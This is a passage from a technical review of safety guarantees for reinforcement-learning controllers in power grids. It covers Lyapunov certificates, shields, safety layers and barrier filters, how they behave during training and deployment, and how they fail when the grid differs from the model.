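Vᵢ(t+1) ≤ Σⱼ γᵢⱼVⱼ(t) + ψ|dᵢ(t)|, with Σⱼ γᵢⱼ ≤ 1 − ε.

The sums cover the unit and its neighbours, dᵢ is the disturbance at the unit, and γᵢⱼ, ψ and ε are constants. For example, suppose a unit's own function has a weight of 0.5 and the functions of its two neighbours have weights of 0.2 each. If the largest value in the network is 1 and there is no disturbance, the unit's next value is at most 0.9. When every unit meets such a condition, deviations shrink everywhere, and the bound on the effect of disturbances does not grow with the size of the network.

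The verifier needs to check only one unit and its neighbours at a time, and units with identical equations and equivalent positions can share a certificate. Zhou and colleagues apply this approach to simulated vehicle platoons, drone formations and a microgrid of inverters, and train neural controllers together with the certificates. Real inverters and lines are rarely identical, but for some models, a certificate that holds at the extreme parameter values also holds for every combination in between.

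In *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis*, Han, Xu and Zhang (2025) build one energy function from nine small networks that represent types of buses, lines and pairs of buses. The networks can be reused on grids with different layouts, provided those grids contain the same types of components and have lossless lines. The researchers use a solver to check small grids, starting at six buses, and random samples to test grids with 50 buses or more. They argue that success at both sizes makes a rigorous guarantee for medium-sized grids almost certain, but this is an extrapolation.

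The largest system certified in this recent work is a modified 118-bus grid. *Compositional and Equilibrium-Free Stability Certification for Power Systems* (Yang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) combines a certificate for each device with a condition on the network that connects them. The certificates are not neural Lyapunov functions. Part II checks the network condition with a distributed algorithm whose speed still depends on tuning and network size. The largest single neural Lyapunov function for a whole network covers Liu and colleagues' five substations, and the largest that a solver has checked covers four.

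### A Lyapunov condition on accumulated cost

In 2018, Chow and co-authors used Lyapunov functions for a different purpose, to keep a learned policy within a budget. Their setting is a constrained Markov decision process, which Kushwaha and Biron define as an ordinary decision process with additional constraint costs. If c is the constraint cost of one step and d the budget for the expected total, the method uses a non-negative function L with

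E[c(s, a) + L(s′)] ≤ L(s) and L(s₀) ≤ d,

where s₀ is the starting state and s′ is the state after action a. L(s) acts as the budget that remains in state s. Adding up the first condition over all steps shows that the expected total cost is at most L(s₀), and therefore at most d. To construct L, Chow and co-authors start from a policy that already meets the budget.

Suppose a microgrid may leave an average of 2 kWh of demand unserved per day. If the remaining budget is 1.2 kWh, an action expected to leave 0.3 kWh unserved is acceptable only if the average remaining budget afterwards is at most 0.9 kWh. Because the limit applies to an average, the microgrid can leave much more than 2 kWh unserved on a single day. The limit also does not ensure that the microgrid returns to an equilibrium. Its frequency could oscillate while the schedule stayed within budget, because the budget counts only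 unserved energy.

*Lyapunov-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Microgrid Energy Management* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "Lyapunov" in this second sense. It formulates energy management as a constrained decision process and uses a Lyapunov-based method to keep each policy update within a safe boundary. The guarantee therefore applies to the operating constraints in the decision process, not to frequency or voltage stability.

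Hao and colleagues report that, in numerical studies, the method learned an effective policy, kept the microgrid safe and performed very well economically. Their framework also contains an optimisation model that checks proposed schedules and corrects unsafe ones, much like the safety layers described earlier. The framework's good results therefore cannot be credited to the Lyapunov condition alone.

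## What the guarantees cover during training and after deployment

A policy changes thousands of times while it learns and usually stays fixed after deployment. Some guarantees come from the form of the policy, so they apply to every version that training produces. Others come from a component that corrects the policy's actions, and they apply only while that component is running. Below, "filter" means any such component, whether a shield, a safety layer or a barrier filter.

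### The mechanisms by phase

Every entry in the table assumes that the grid behaves like the model behind the guarantee.

| Mechanism | At each training step | Frozen policy | What must keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield from a full safety game | All rules hold | Same | Shield and state measurements |
| One-step shield | The next state passes the test, if some action passes | Same | One-step simulation |
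| Safety layer for voltage | Settled voltages meet the limits, if a solution exists | Same | Solver and grid data |
| Gauge map | The state stays in the invariant set | Same | The map and full state measurements |
| Barrier filter | The state stays within its limits, if power suffices | Same | Filter, state estimates and power reserve |
| Monotone frequency controller | Every intermediate policy is stable | Stable | The controller alone |
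| Monotone voltage controller | Every intermediate policy is stable, if all meet the slope or step limit | Stable, if it meets the limit | The controller, at the assumed update rate |
| Lyapunov function checked by a solver | Nothing before the check | Stable from the certified region | Nothing, but any change needs a new check |
| Lyapunov condition on accumulated cost | Expected cost within budget, if every update meets the condition | Same | Nothing |
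| Penalty in the reward | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

A filter's guarantee comes only from the filter, so the operator has to keep the filter running and supplied with measurements for as long as the policy controls the grid. If a communication failure cuts off the measurements, the guarantee no longer holds, even though the policy hasn't changed.

Barrier filters need a small correction during training because simulators move in discrete steps, while the barrier condition applies to continuous time. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025), a study of robots, proves a bound on the resulting error for a system whose speed the controller sets directly. For example, a frequency band of ±0.5 Hz can be written as the barrier function h = 0.25 − x², where x is the deviation in Hz. If α(h) = h and the frequency changes by at most 1 Hz per second, the bound allows h to fall to −0.01 with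 steps of 0.01 seconds, which is a deviation of 0.51 Hz. With steps of 0.1 seconds, it allows a deviation of 0.59 Hz.

A monotone voltage controller can be stable at the end of training even if earlier versions were not. Consider a bus with X = 0.5 whose inverter updates once a second, which is stable only if the slope stays below 4. If training takes the slope from 2 to 5 and then back to 3, the final policy is stable, but the version with a slope of 5 multiplies the voltage error by −1.5 at every update. This does no harm in a simulator, but on a live feeder the designer would have to cap the slope throughout training, as Cui, Li and Zhang do.

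Some guarantees also apply to policy updates rather than individual actions. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, consider updates in which the direction that raises the reward conflicts with the direction that lowers predicted risk. Their method removes the opposing part of each direction before combining them. They prove that this update raises the reward and lowers predicted risk if the gradients are exact and the step is small enough. But training algorithms normally estimate gradients from samples, and a policy whose risk is falling may still be unsafe.

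### Which action the learner records

A reinforcement-learning algorithm learns from records that each contain a state, an action, a reward and the next state. When a filter changes a proposed action, the reward and next state result from the executed action, but the designer can record either one. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares four options: recording the proposed action, the proposed action with a penalty for needing correction, the executed action, or both the penalised proposal and the executed action as separate records.

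In the single-bus voltage example, the policy proposes a reactive power injection of 0.4 p.u., and the safety layer changes it to −0.2. Suppose the reward is −q², which favors using less reactive power. Every proposal above −0.2 leads to the same executed action and the same reward of −0.04. If the record contains the proposed action, 0.4 earns the same reward as −0.2, so training doesn't push the policy away from 0.4. The policy performs well with the layer in place, but without it the voltage would rise to 1.08 p.u.

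With a penalty for corrections, the learner earns a higher reward by proposing the safe action itself. If the penalty is 0.1 times the size of the correction, proposing 0.4 earns −0.10, while proposing the safe action, −0.2, still earns −0.04.

Recording the executed action links each action to its true result, but it can mislead on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which estimate improvements from actions that the current policy chose. If the policy almost always proposes values near 0.4, a batch that records executed values of −0.2 misrepresents its behaviour. Off-policy algorithms, such as TD3 and SAC, can learn from actions that the current policy did not choose.

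### Gradients through a projection

Some algorithms calculate how the reward changes with the executed action and then trace that change back through the projection to the policy. If one linear limit aᵀq ≤ b is binding, the projection and its derivative are

q = qπ − a(aᵀqπ − b)/‖a‖² and ∂q/∂qπ = I − aaᵀ/‖a‖²,

where I is the identity matrix. The derivative removes the part of any change that points towards or away from the limit.

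In the two-bus feeder, the limit on the voltage at bus 2 has a = (0.04, 0.10). When only this limit is binding, raising the proposed injection at bus 2 by 0.1 p.u. raises the executed injection there by only 0.014 p.u. and lowers the injection at bus 1 by 0.034 p.u. If both voltage limits are binding, the derivative of the executed injections with respect to the proposed ones is zero, so the policy receives no gradient through the safety layer from that state, however far its proposal is from the safe set.

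Krasowski and colleagues cite Gros and co-authors (2020), who argue that policy-gradient methods must include the projection in the gradient to learn stably. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, needs no such change if it records the proposed action. Krasowski and colleagues consider it unclear whether the gradient correction is necessary in practice or whether a penalty is enough.

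Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) combine the two ideas in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*. Their filter is a formula that the training algorithm can differentiate, and an extra loss term trains the policy to need less correction. They apply it to a simulated four-legged robot. The filter relies on a neural network that predicts whether the robot will fail within a set number of steps, so it is only as reliable as those predictions.

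Projection also changes which actions the learner tries, because it moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe set. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, an action on the edge often left few safe actions for the next step. A few unsafe proposals in a row could leave almost none, and small numerical errors then made the optimisation problem unsolvable. A frequency controller could have the same problem, but reactive-power control in the linear voltage model would not.

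### A controlled comparison

Krasowski and colleagues gave all the filters the same set of safe states to make the comparison fair. The main task was to stabilise a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane under random disturbances. They trained five algorithms, including discrete and continuous versions of PPO, with ten random seeds each. One filter replaced unsafe actions with the closest safe ones, and another replaced them with randomly chosen safe ones. The table lists how often each filter still changed the action after training.

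| Algorithm and filter | Record proposed action | Record proposed action with penalty | Record executed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous PPO, random replacement | 23% | 10% | 86% |
| Continuous PPO, projection | 47% | 44% | 68% |
| TD3, random replacement | 12% | 13% | 7% |
| TD3, projection | 26% | 26% | 28% |
| SAC, random replacement | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| SAC, projection | 52% | 49% | 49% |

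Projection left the policies much more dependent on correction than random replacement did in most of these comparisons. With SAC, projection changed about half of all actions, while random replacement changed one in twenty. A likely reason is that projection returns an action close to the proposed one that often works well, whereas a random action usually disrupts the policy's behavior. Under random replacement, the policy then has more to gain from staying within the safe set.

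Random replacement also gave SAC a better reward than projection, −0.15 compared with about −0.19 (values closer to zero are better). Continuous PPO with random replacement scored −0.39 when it recorded the proposed action, −0.28 with the penalty, and −0.43 when it recorded the executed action. The −0.43 score fits the concern about on-policy algorithms.

During training, the penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both filters, averaged over the five algorithms. Krasowski and colleagues also conclude that recording the executed action helps projection. In their tests of the finished policies, however, doing so slightly helped the off-policy algorithms but made both versions of PPO worse.

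No policy with a filter violated the safety constraints during training or in the 30 test episodes. The theory predicts this, because the simulated disturbances came from the set that the safety check assumed. Without a filter, safety varied greatly with the algorithm. The finished policies of TD3, SAC and continuous PPO had violation rates of 94% to 96%, while discrete PPO had no violations in the final test and earned a reward of −0.11, the same as its best filtered version.

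Krasowski and colleagues recommend projection only if the designer already has a barrier function or a predictive controller. This contradicts common practice in power systems. However, their benchmark covers only a quadrotor and an inverted pendulum, two small mechanical systems in which an action limits which later actions are safe, so its ranking may not apply to voltage control.

Krasowski and colleagues summarise a 2023 study by Ceusters and co-authors of systems that manage several forms of energy. Two replacement filters also gave better performance early in training there than learning without a filter. In this study, however, replacing unsafe actions with those of a fixed fallback controller worked better than replacing them with randomly chosen safe actions.

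### Removing the filter after training

A policy that fully learned the constraints would no longer need its filter. Yang and colleagues tested this in a simulation where a robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. They trained policies with a barrier filter, with a reward term that penalised unsafe proposals and large corrections, with both, and with neither. They measured how often each policy reached the goal in 1,000 random environments.

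| Training | Filter on during test | Filter off during test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

The policy trained with the filter as its only safety measure did well until Yang and colleagues switched the filter off. It then did worse than the policy trained with no safety measures. The filter had prevented collisions during training, so the filtered policy had no chance to learn from them as the other policy had.

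Without the filter, most of the remaining safety came from the reward term. With that term, adding the filter during training raised the success rate only from 91.9% to 92.7%, a difference that chance could easily produce in 1,000 tests. The increase was larger, from 87.6% to 91.7%, when random disturbances were added to the robot's motion. Yang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so some of this gap may also be due to luck in training.

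Removing the filter from the policy trained with both raised the number of failures from 10 to 73 per 1,000 tests. The resulting success rate of 92.7% was measured in one set of environments and is not guaranteed in others. The same is true of Shi and colleagues' voltage policies that run without a safety layer.

Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot in simulation and ran it on hardware without a filter, partly because noisy position estimates make one hard to use. The robot avoided obstacles even when commanded to walk into them, and it climbed stairs 0.3 metres high, which a policy trained without the barrier method could not do. Yang and colleagues reported no failure rate for these demonstrations. A grid operator who removed a filter for similar reasons would have to rely on the same kind of evidence.

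### When safety during training matters

If all training happens in a simulator, safety during training matters mainly for its effect on the finished policy. In the quadrotor and pendulum tests, policies with a filter started with higher rewards and learned about as fast or faster than policies without one. A filter leaves fewer actions to explore, which can speed up learning. But Krasowski and colleagues note that a policy trained without a filter may sometimes learn more about the system, because its training includes the effects of unsafe actions.

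A fault can push grid voltages outside their limits whatever the controller does. A policy trained only inside the limits has not been trained to recover from such a state. The designer can include faults in the simulation, or add artificial examples, as Yuan, Cavraro and colleagues do for their voltage controllers.

It also makes sense to train with the filter if it will stay in place after deployment. Otherwise, the policy learns how the grid responds to its own proposals, but once deployed, the filter changes some of them. In the voltage example, a policy trained without the filter might raise its proposal from 0.4 to 0.5 to get a stronger effect, but the filter would output −0.2 in both cases.

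Su and colleagues propose that a controller learning on a live grid start with conservative control and update its policy from operating data. This could help it adapt to new solar panels, ageing equipment or changed operating rules, but every exploratory action would affect real customers.

### Learning while the grid is in operation

A fixed filter can protect a policy that keeps learning. For monotone controllers, the theorems prove only that each fixed policy is stable, and switching between stable policies at the wrong moments can still make a grid unstable.

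For example, take an isolated grid with a controller that responds to the accumulated frequency deviation s:

dω/dt = −0.1ω − ks, ds/dt = ω

The frequency returns to nominal for any fixed positive k. Suppose instead that updates raise k from 1 to 4 each time s is farthest from zero and lower it to 1 each time s passes through zero. The weaker controller lets s move farther from zero, and the stronger one then drives it back harder. The frequency deviation when s passes through zero grows by 78% about every 2.3 seconds, even though both controllers are monotone.

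The proof fails here because the Lyapunov function for this kind of controller contains the learned function, so an update to the controller changes the Lyapunov function and can raise its value. For one generator connected to a large grid, with no integral term, the energy function doesn't depend on the controller, so the energy cannot rise whichever monotone controller is active and whenever updates occur. For integral controllers, an operator could wait until the grid has settled before changing the policy, and adjust s at the same time as the change so that the power output does not jump.

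Other methods adapt the filter as well as the policy. Krasowski and colleagues describe a method by Marvi and Kiumarsi (2022) that learns a controller and a system model together and makes its barrier function less conservative at each iteration. The method's safety proof covers only linear systems without disturbances, so it would not apply directly to a grid with changing loads.

Learning how large disturbances can be is also risky. In the earlier example of a barrier filter for a single frequency, the limit is 0.5 Hz. If the designer allows for a shortfall of up to 1.0, the filter requires at least 0.375 units of power when the frequency is 0.4 Hz low. Suppose the largest shortfall over several months is 0.8, and an adaptive filter lowers its bound to that value. It now requires only 0.175 units at the same frequency, which leaves the policy more freedom. If a shortfall of 1.0 then occurs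 and the policy provides only the required power, the frequency settles 0.61 Hz low, whereas the original bound would have kept it within the limit.

The largest disturbance in past data is not a safe bound unless the designer has a separate reason to rule out larger ones. Krasowski and colleagues describe a method by Fulton and Platzer (2019) that uses several candidate models and checks them against observed transitions. Its guarantee requires at least one of the models to be correct at all times. For a grid, the candidates could include a model for each line that might be out of service, but a combination of outages that no model covers would invalidate the guarantee.

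### From simulation to live equipment

In much of this research, "deployment" means running the finished policy in a simulator. Krasowski and colleagues use the word for their 30 simulated test episodes. Their survey identifies 47 papers on reinforcement learning with hard safety guarantees, six of them on power systems. It lists all six as using high-fidelity simulators and none as including physical experiments. The term "high-fidelity" overstates the realism of Tabas and Zhang's linear grid model.

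Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects a physical controller to a real-time computer simulation of a grid. It exposes the controller to real processing delays and signal errors without endangering a live grid. Liu, Zheng and Lu used this method in their railway tests, but their controllers were not learned, so the tests do not show how a learned policy behaves on hardware.

Su and colleagues list reinforcement-learning systems that have controlled real energy equipment.

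| System | Where it ran | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbine tuner from Siemens Energy and the Dubai utility DEWA | Four gas turbines | Potential for lower emissions and less seasonal tuning |
| Google and DeepMind cooling control | Two commercial facilities | Energy savings of about 9% and 13% |
| TELUS cooling control | Small data centres in Canada | Nearly 12% less electricity a year |
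| SAB heating and ventilation control | A 15,000 m² building in northern Europe | 54% lower spending |
| DeepThermal combustion control | Four coal-fired power plants in China | Combustion efficiency up by as much as 0.52% |

None of these systems controls grid frequency, bus voltages or line switching. Operators also have more time to intervene in heating, cooling and combustion than in a frequency disturbance. An earlier cooling system for Google's data centres acted every five minutes, and a local control system verified each action before carrying it out. This check resembles a shield, although Su and colleagues do not describe a formal proof for it.

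DeepThermal uses Lagrangian relaxation, a safe reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the weight of a penalty during training. Su and colleagues class it among the methods that encourage constraint satisfaction without guaranteeing it. DeepThermal trained on one to two years of plant records rather than by experimenting on the plants, which avoided unsafe exploration. The reported experiments lasted between 1 and 1.5 hours.

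Su and colleagues do not separate ordinary from safe reinforcement learning in this list because, they reason, any system used in practice must already follow safe principles. That may be true of the engineering around the policy, but it doesn't show that the policy has a guarantee. They mainly report savings and efficiency gains, and give no rates of constraint violation.

They propose deploying safe reinforcement learning first in microgrids, buildings and programmes that adjust customers' demand, then in regional voltage control and generator dispatch, and later in frequency stability. For now, they advise against using it for protection relays, which must respond to every type of fault within milliseconds, or for core dispatch tasks with strict safety requirements.

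Su and colleagues write that regulators typically demand strong theoretical guarantees, comprehensive validation and interpretable decisions. They cite no regulation or grid code for this, so the claim is better evidence of what researchers expect than of what an operator must prove. They also call for regulators and standards bodies to write guidelines for validating and deploying learned controllers. The British and European frequency limits quoted earlier define acceptable frequencies but do not specify how to test a learned policy.

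A field trial alone would take a long time to show that violations are rare. If violations occur independently at a constant rate, a full year without one rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about three a year. To rule out rates above one in ten years, the trial would have to run without a violation for about 30 years, or for a year on 30 comparable grids. The policy would also have to stay the same during the trial, because each update could change the violation rate.

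## How the guarantees fail when the grid differs from the model

A real grid can differ from the model behind a guarantee in its parameters, physics, measurements or disturbances. A difference matters only if the proof or a check during operation uses the quantity that is wrong. The condition for a monotone frequency controller contains no inertia or line data, so errors in those data do not invalidate it. The step limit for a voltage controller depends on X, and an error in X can make a stable controller unstable.

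### Wrong parameters or topology

For the one-bus voltage controller with slope 10 and step size ε, each update multiplies the voltage error by 1 − ε − 10εX. With ε = 0.3 and X = 0.5, the factor is −0.8, so the voltage overshoots but the error dies out. If the utility then opens one switch and closes another so that power reaches the bus by a longer route with X = 2, the factor becomes −5.3, and an error of 0.001 p.u. grows to about 0.15 p.u. in three updates.

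Only one part of the stability proof fails. The controller is still monotone, but the largest stable step, 2/(1 + 10X), has dropped from 0.333 to 0.095. A step of 0.07 is below both limits and multiplies the error at each update by 0.58 on the original grid and by −0.47 on the changed one. A designer who knows only that X lies between 0.5 and 2 can therefore choose a step that works for the whole range. This step is slower on the original grid, where it takes nine updates to bring the error below 1%, instead of one with the ideal step.

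The immediate danger for a safety layer is overestimating X, the opposite of the error that endangers the monotone controller. In the single-bus example with v̂ = 1.06, the layer assumes X = 0.05 and absorbs 0.2 p.u. of reactive power to bring the voltage down to 1.05 p.u. If X is really 0.025, the voltage falls only to 1.055 p.u., which is still above the limit.

If the layer recalculates v̂ from each new voltage reading, and the policy keeps proposing too much reactive power, each step multiplies the distance from the limit by 1 − X/X̂, where X̂ is the assumed value of X. The violation halves at every step when X is half of X̂, but when X is more than twice X̂, the corrections overshoot by growing amounts, so an underestimate this large is dangerous for the layer too.

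Barrier filters tolerate errors in some model parameters but not others. In the earlier example with a 0.5 Hz limit and a shortfall of 0.8, a wrong inertia constant changes how fast the frequency approaches the limit, but the filter still stops it at the limit. If the grid's natural damping is only half the assumed value, the frequency settles 0.71 Hz below nominal, because the filter's calculation includes power that generators and loads do not supply.

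### Learning an unknown topology during operation

*Online Learning for Robust Voltage Control Under Uncertain Grid Topology* (Yeh, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that operators may reconfigure parts of a distribution grid as often as every hour, and that a utility may lack up-to-date records where it does not own the solar panels and batteries. The paper's controller is not given X, the matrix that relates changes in reactive power to changes in voltage, in advance. It narrows down the possible values of X while it regulates the voltage.

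After each step, the algorithm keeps every pair of a matrix X and a noise bound η that fits all the recorded data:

|vᵢ(t+1) − vᵢ(t) − (Xu(t))ᵢ| ≤ η for every bus i and every recorded step t

Here u(t) is the change in reactive power, v holds the squared voltages, and η bounds how much loads and solar output can change any of them in one step. As an example with voltages instead of squared voltages, suppose X at one bus is between 0.5 and 2 and η is at most 0.005 p.u. The inverter reduces its injection by 0.02 p.u., and the voltage falls by 0.038 p.u. The reduction must have caused at least 0.033 p.u. of that fall, so X is at least 1.65, and this single observation rules out the old topology.

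From the remaining pairs, the algorithm picks the one closest to its previous choice. It then looks for the action that minimizes its objective function while keeping the predicted voltages inside the limits by a margin. The margin grows with the size of the action, because an error in X affects the predicted voltages more when the action is large.

Yeh and colleagues prove that the number of steps with a voltage violation is at most

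(2γ/ρ) × (diameter of the initial set) + 1.

The constant ρ is the largest model error the controller tolerates, and γ compares the distance the chosen model moves with the shortest distance it could have moved. A violation can occur only when the chosen model is wrong by more than ρ. The data from that violation then rule the model out, so the controller must choose a different one. Because the initial set of models is bounded, the chosen model eventually stops moving.

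The proof assumes that the designer knows an upper bound on η and a bounded, convex set that contains the true X. It also assumes that the inverters have enough reactive power to hold the voltages inside the limits, with a margin, for every X in that set.

The bound is finite but far too large to be useful. For a grid with 55 buses besides the substation, the algorithm learns 1,541 numbers, and the simple selection method used in the experiment has a γ of about 10²⁴⁶⁰. The best known method lowers γ to about 770, but with the experiment's settings the bound would still be at least 11 million steps, or more than two years of continuous violations at six seconds a step. The theorem also does not limit the size of a violation. Yeh and colleagues point out that their method does much better in practice than this worst case.

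Their test simulated one day, or 14,400 steps, on the 56-bus grid from Southern California Edison, with reactive-power control at every bus. The table lists the number of steps with a violation, averaged over four random starting models.

| Known at the start | Linear model | Full power flow |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 662 | 16 |
| Layout of the first 14 buses | 917 | 0.5 |
| Layout and line data of the first 14 buses | 1,086 | 0.5 |
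| Everything | 88 | 0 |

In the full power-flow simulation, a controller that knew nothing about the grid's layout broke the limits in about 0.1% of steps, and its worst violation averaged about 0.01 p.u. In the linear simulation, it broke them in 4.6% of steps, and partial knowledge of the layout seemed to increase violations. This may be chance, since there were only four runs and the standard deviation in the first row was 435 steps, although Yeh and colleagues also note that a more accurate model did not always lead to fewer violations.

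The theorem does not explain these results, because the test breaks its third assumption, which requires more than ±0.528 MVar of reactive power at each bus. The inverters had only ±0.24 MVar. This made the test hard, since even a controller with perfect foresight would have needed ±0.238 MVar in the linear simulation. However, Yeh and colleagues also made the test easier by centring the initial set of models on the true X and taking the range of uncontrolled voltages from the same day's data, neither of which a utility would have.

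If the topology changes during operation, new data may contradict every remaining model. The algorithm then discards its data and starts again from the initial set of models. Yeh and colleagues demonstrate this by replacing two lines at midday. A contradiction proves that the grid has changed only if the noise bound is correct, and noise can mask a small change for a long time. To save computation, the implementation checks only the 20 latest observations and 80 random earlier ones, which can delay detection further.

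The theorem covers a single fixed X, so the count of permitted violations restarts after each reset. Yeh and colleagues leave continually changing topologies to future work. Frequency control has the same gap. Tao, Roy and colleagues note in *Robust adaptation in dynamically switching load frequency control* that heuristics for adapting controllers lack stability guarantees, especially when the topology switches.

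### Inertia that changes during operation

Inertia falls when solar and wind power displace synchronous generators, and rises when the generators return. A monotone controller is stable at every fixed level of inertia. The proof requires the energy function V to keep falling, but V contains the term ½Mω², where M is the inertia and ω is the deviation from nominal frequency. If M jumps from 1 to 4 while ω is nonzero, this term quadruples at once, and the proof does not cover such a jump.

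*On the stability properties of power networks with time-varying inertia* (2023) shows that repeated jumps in inertia at a single bus can turn an arbitrarily small frequency deviation into large oscillations. Synchronous generators start and stop slowly, but some inverters imitate inertia in software, whose settings can change quickly.

One repair is to use a single Lyapunov function that falls at every inertia level, so that no sequence of switches between levels can raise it. In *Learning Invariant Stabilizing Controllers for Frequency Regulation under Variable Inertia*, Srivastava, Hidalgo-Gonzalez and Cortés (2022) look for a matrix P and a linear controller that make V = xᵀPx fall at every inertia level on a list. They prove that a solution always exists for the linearised swing equation with constant damping, even if each bus uses only its own angle and frequency. The controller does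 not need to know the current inertia. They train it to imitate optimal responses to known inertia sequences, subject to the stability condition.

A single linear rule for all inertia levels is a compromise. *Stability-Constrained Learning for Frequency Regulation in Power Grids with Variable Inertia* (2024) adds a neural network to a linear controller and again certifies stability with a quadratic Lyapunov function. In 100 inertia scenarios on a 12-bus grid, the combined controller's average control cost was less than half that of an optimised linear controller.

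Another repair accepts the jumps in V but limits how often they occur. If V falls at a rate of at least λ between switches and each switch multiplies it by at most μ, V shrinks in the long run when the average time between switches exceeds

ln μ / λ.

If V halves every two seconds and a switch can quadruple it, the average gap must exceed four seconds.

Feng, Cui and colleagues, in *Online Event-Triggered Switching for Frequency Control in Power Grids with Variable Inertia*, use this argument for PI controllers whose proportional part is a monotone neural network. They train one controller for each inertia level and switch between them. All the controllers share the same linear integral part, so changing the controller does not change the Lyapunov function V. This removes the danger of switching between stable controllers described in the previous section, but V still jumps when the inertia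 changes.

Feng and colleagues prove that a sufficient gap exists but do not calculate it. They argue that the condition holds easily because inertia changes hourly while control acts within seconds. This is reasonable when generators start and stop as planned, but in a cascade of failures several may disconnect within seconds, and each loss changes the inertia and disturbs the frequency at the same time.

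Stability at every inertia level also says little about performance. Feng and colleagues tested each controller at each level on the 39-bus system, with these average costs:

| Controller trained for | 30% inertia | 100% inertia | 500% inertia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% inertia | 22.5 | 22.7 | 23.8 |
| 100% inertia | 335.1 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| 500% inertia | 488.1 | 13.1 | 10.5 |

At low inertia, the controllers trained for higher inertia took large actions and caused frequency oscillations. Their costs had a standard deviation of only about 3 despite random disturbances, which suggests that they swung between their power limits in every test.

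The theorem predicts stability in all nine cases, but it leaves out the power limits and assumes continuous control, while the simulation used steps of 0.01 seconds. In an isolated grid without damping, a controller with slope K that updates every Δt seconds multiplies the frequency deviation by 1 − KΔt/M at each update. With K = 10 and M = 0.1, a single update removes the deviation. At 30% of that inertia, the factor is −2.3, which makes the grid unstable. Sampling may therefore explain the high costs.

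When the frequency deviates by more than 0.01 Hz, the switching algorithm tries the controllers in short turns for half a second, favouring those with lower costs, and then keeps the best one for at least three seconds. It does not measure inertia. Estimating inertia first would be more direct, but *Online Estimation of Power System Inertia Using Dynamic Regressor Extension and Mixing* (2018) warns that estimates made after an event may arrive too late for corrective action.

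In 20-second tests where the inertia could change every five seconds, switching had an average cost of 17.3, compared with 21.9 for the best single PI controller, 14.5 for an ideal controller that received each change immediately, and 245 for a PI controller with an unconstrained neural network. Part of the gap between switching and the ideal controller probably comes from trying unsuitable controllers during a disturbance, which can add a lot to the cost, as the low-inertia results show.

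### Missing physics

Better parameter estimates do not help when the model's equations leave out part of the grid's behavior. For example, the energy proof for frequency fails when lines have resistance, and the learned Lyapunov function of Cui and Zhang does not restore the guarantee. Feng and colleagues assume that lines have no losses and that inverters respond immediately, and they leave relaxing both assumptions to future work.

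An inverter's inner control loops delay its response to a command. In an isolated grid without damping, the energy proof holds only if u has the same sign as ω. If u lags, it keeps its old sign briefly after ω crosses zero, and during that time the controller adds energy.

One simple lag does not destabilise this grid, but two lags in series, such as a measurement filter followed by an inner loop, can. With time constants τ₁ and τ₂, the grid is stable only if

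K < M(1/τ₁ + 1/τ₂).

For M = 0.2 and two lags of 0.05 seconds each, the slope must stay below 8. A training algorithm that raises the slope to improve performance could exceed this limit while keeping the controller monotone.

Nonlinear power flow can break a voltage guarantee even when the topology and line data are correct. One example is the one-bus voltage controller with slope 10, step 0.3 and X = 0.5, on a line without resistance. In the linear model, each step multiplies the voltage's deviation from equilibrium by −0.8, whatever the load. With a load of 1 p.u., the exact equations have an equilibrium at 0.977 p.u., well inside the band. Near that equilibrium, however, the voltage changes by 0.63 p.u. per unit of reactive power instead of 0.5. The factor is then about −1.2, so the voltage oscillates away from the equilibrium.

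A step of 0.07 would again be stable here. The margin has to cover the highest sensitivity at any load the grid may carry, and the matrix X does not contain that value. Simulations with the full equations can reveal such a problem, but only at the loads they include.

An analysis can either include limiters in the equations or allow for them in the proof. *Networked dynamics with application to frequency stability of grid-forming power-limiting droop control* (2024) takes the first approach for conventional droop control. When an inverter exceeds its power limit, extra terms change its frequency so that other units take over some of the load. Under mild conditions, the network converges to points that satisfy the optimality conditions of a constrained optimisation problem.

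*Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) shows how the second approach could work. It separates a neural controller into linear weights and nonlinear activation functions, and describes each activation only by a sector, a region between two straight lines through the origin. A Lyapunov condition has to hold for every function in the sector. The same technique could cover a limiter, which also fits into a sector because its output lies between zero and its input. The proof is conservative because it has to allow for many functions that the controller never uses.

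### Measurement error, delay and sampling

A filter enforces its limit on the measured value, which can differ from the true one. In the example with a shortfall of 0.8, if the frequency meter always reads 0.05 Hz too high, the barrier filter lets the frequency settle 0.53 Hz below nominal instead of 0.5 Hz. Tightening the limit by the largest possible meter error compensates for this. Small measurement errors affect stability less, as the San Diego microgrid test with noisy voltage readings showed.

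Delay is more dangerous because it can destroy stability altogether. *Admissible Unit Range of Plug-and-Play Distributed Energy Resource (DER) Systems Under Delay* (2026) attributes delay to digital control, communication and measurement filtering. Activating a reserve power plant also takes time, so *Local versus global stability in dynamical systems with consecutive Hopf-Bifurcations* (2023) writes load-frequency control as a delay differential equation, where the rate of change depends on past as well as present states.

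Consider an isolated grid without damping, where the controller responds to the frequency T seconds ago:

M dω/dt = −Kω(t − T)

Without a delay, the deviation dies out for any positive K. With M = 0.2 and K = 4, it falls by 63% in 0.05 seconds.

*Impact of Communication Delay and Sampling on Small-Signal Stability* (2025) gives the delay margin, the largest delay a grid can tolerate, as the phase margin divided by the gain crossover frequency. At the crossover frequency, a signal returns from one trip around the control loop with its size unchanged. For this grid, that frequency is K/M = 20 radians per second. The phase margin is how much further the loop could shift the signal at that frequency before the signal reinforced itself. For this grid, it is a quarter of a cycle, or π/2 radians. The delay margin is therefore 1.57/20, or 0.079 seconds.

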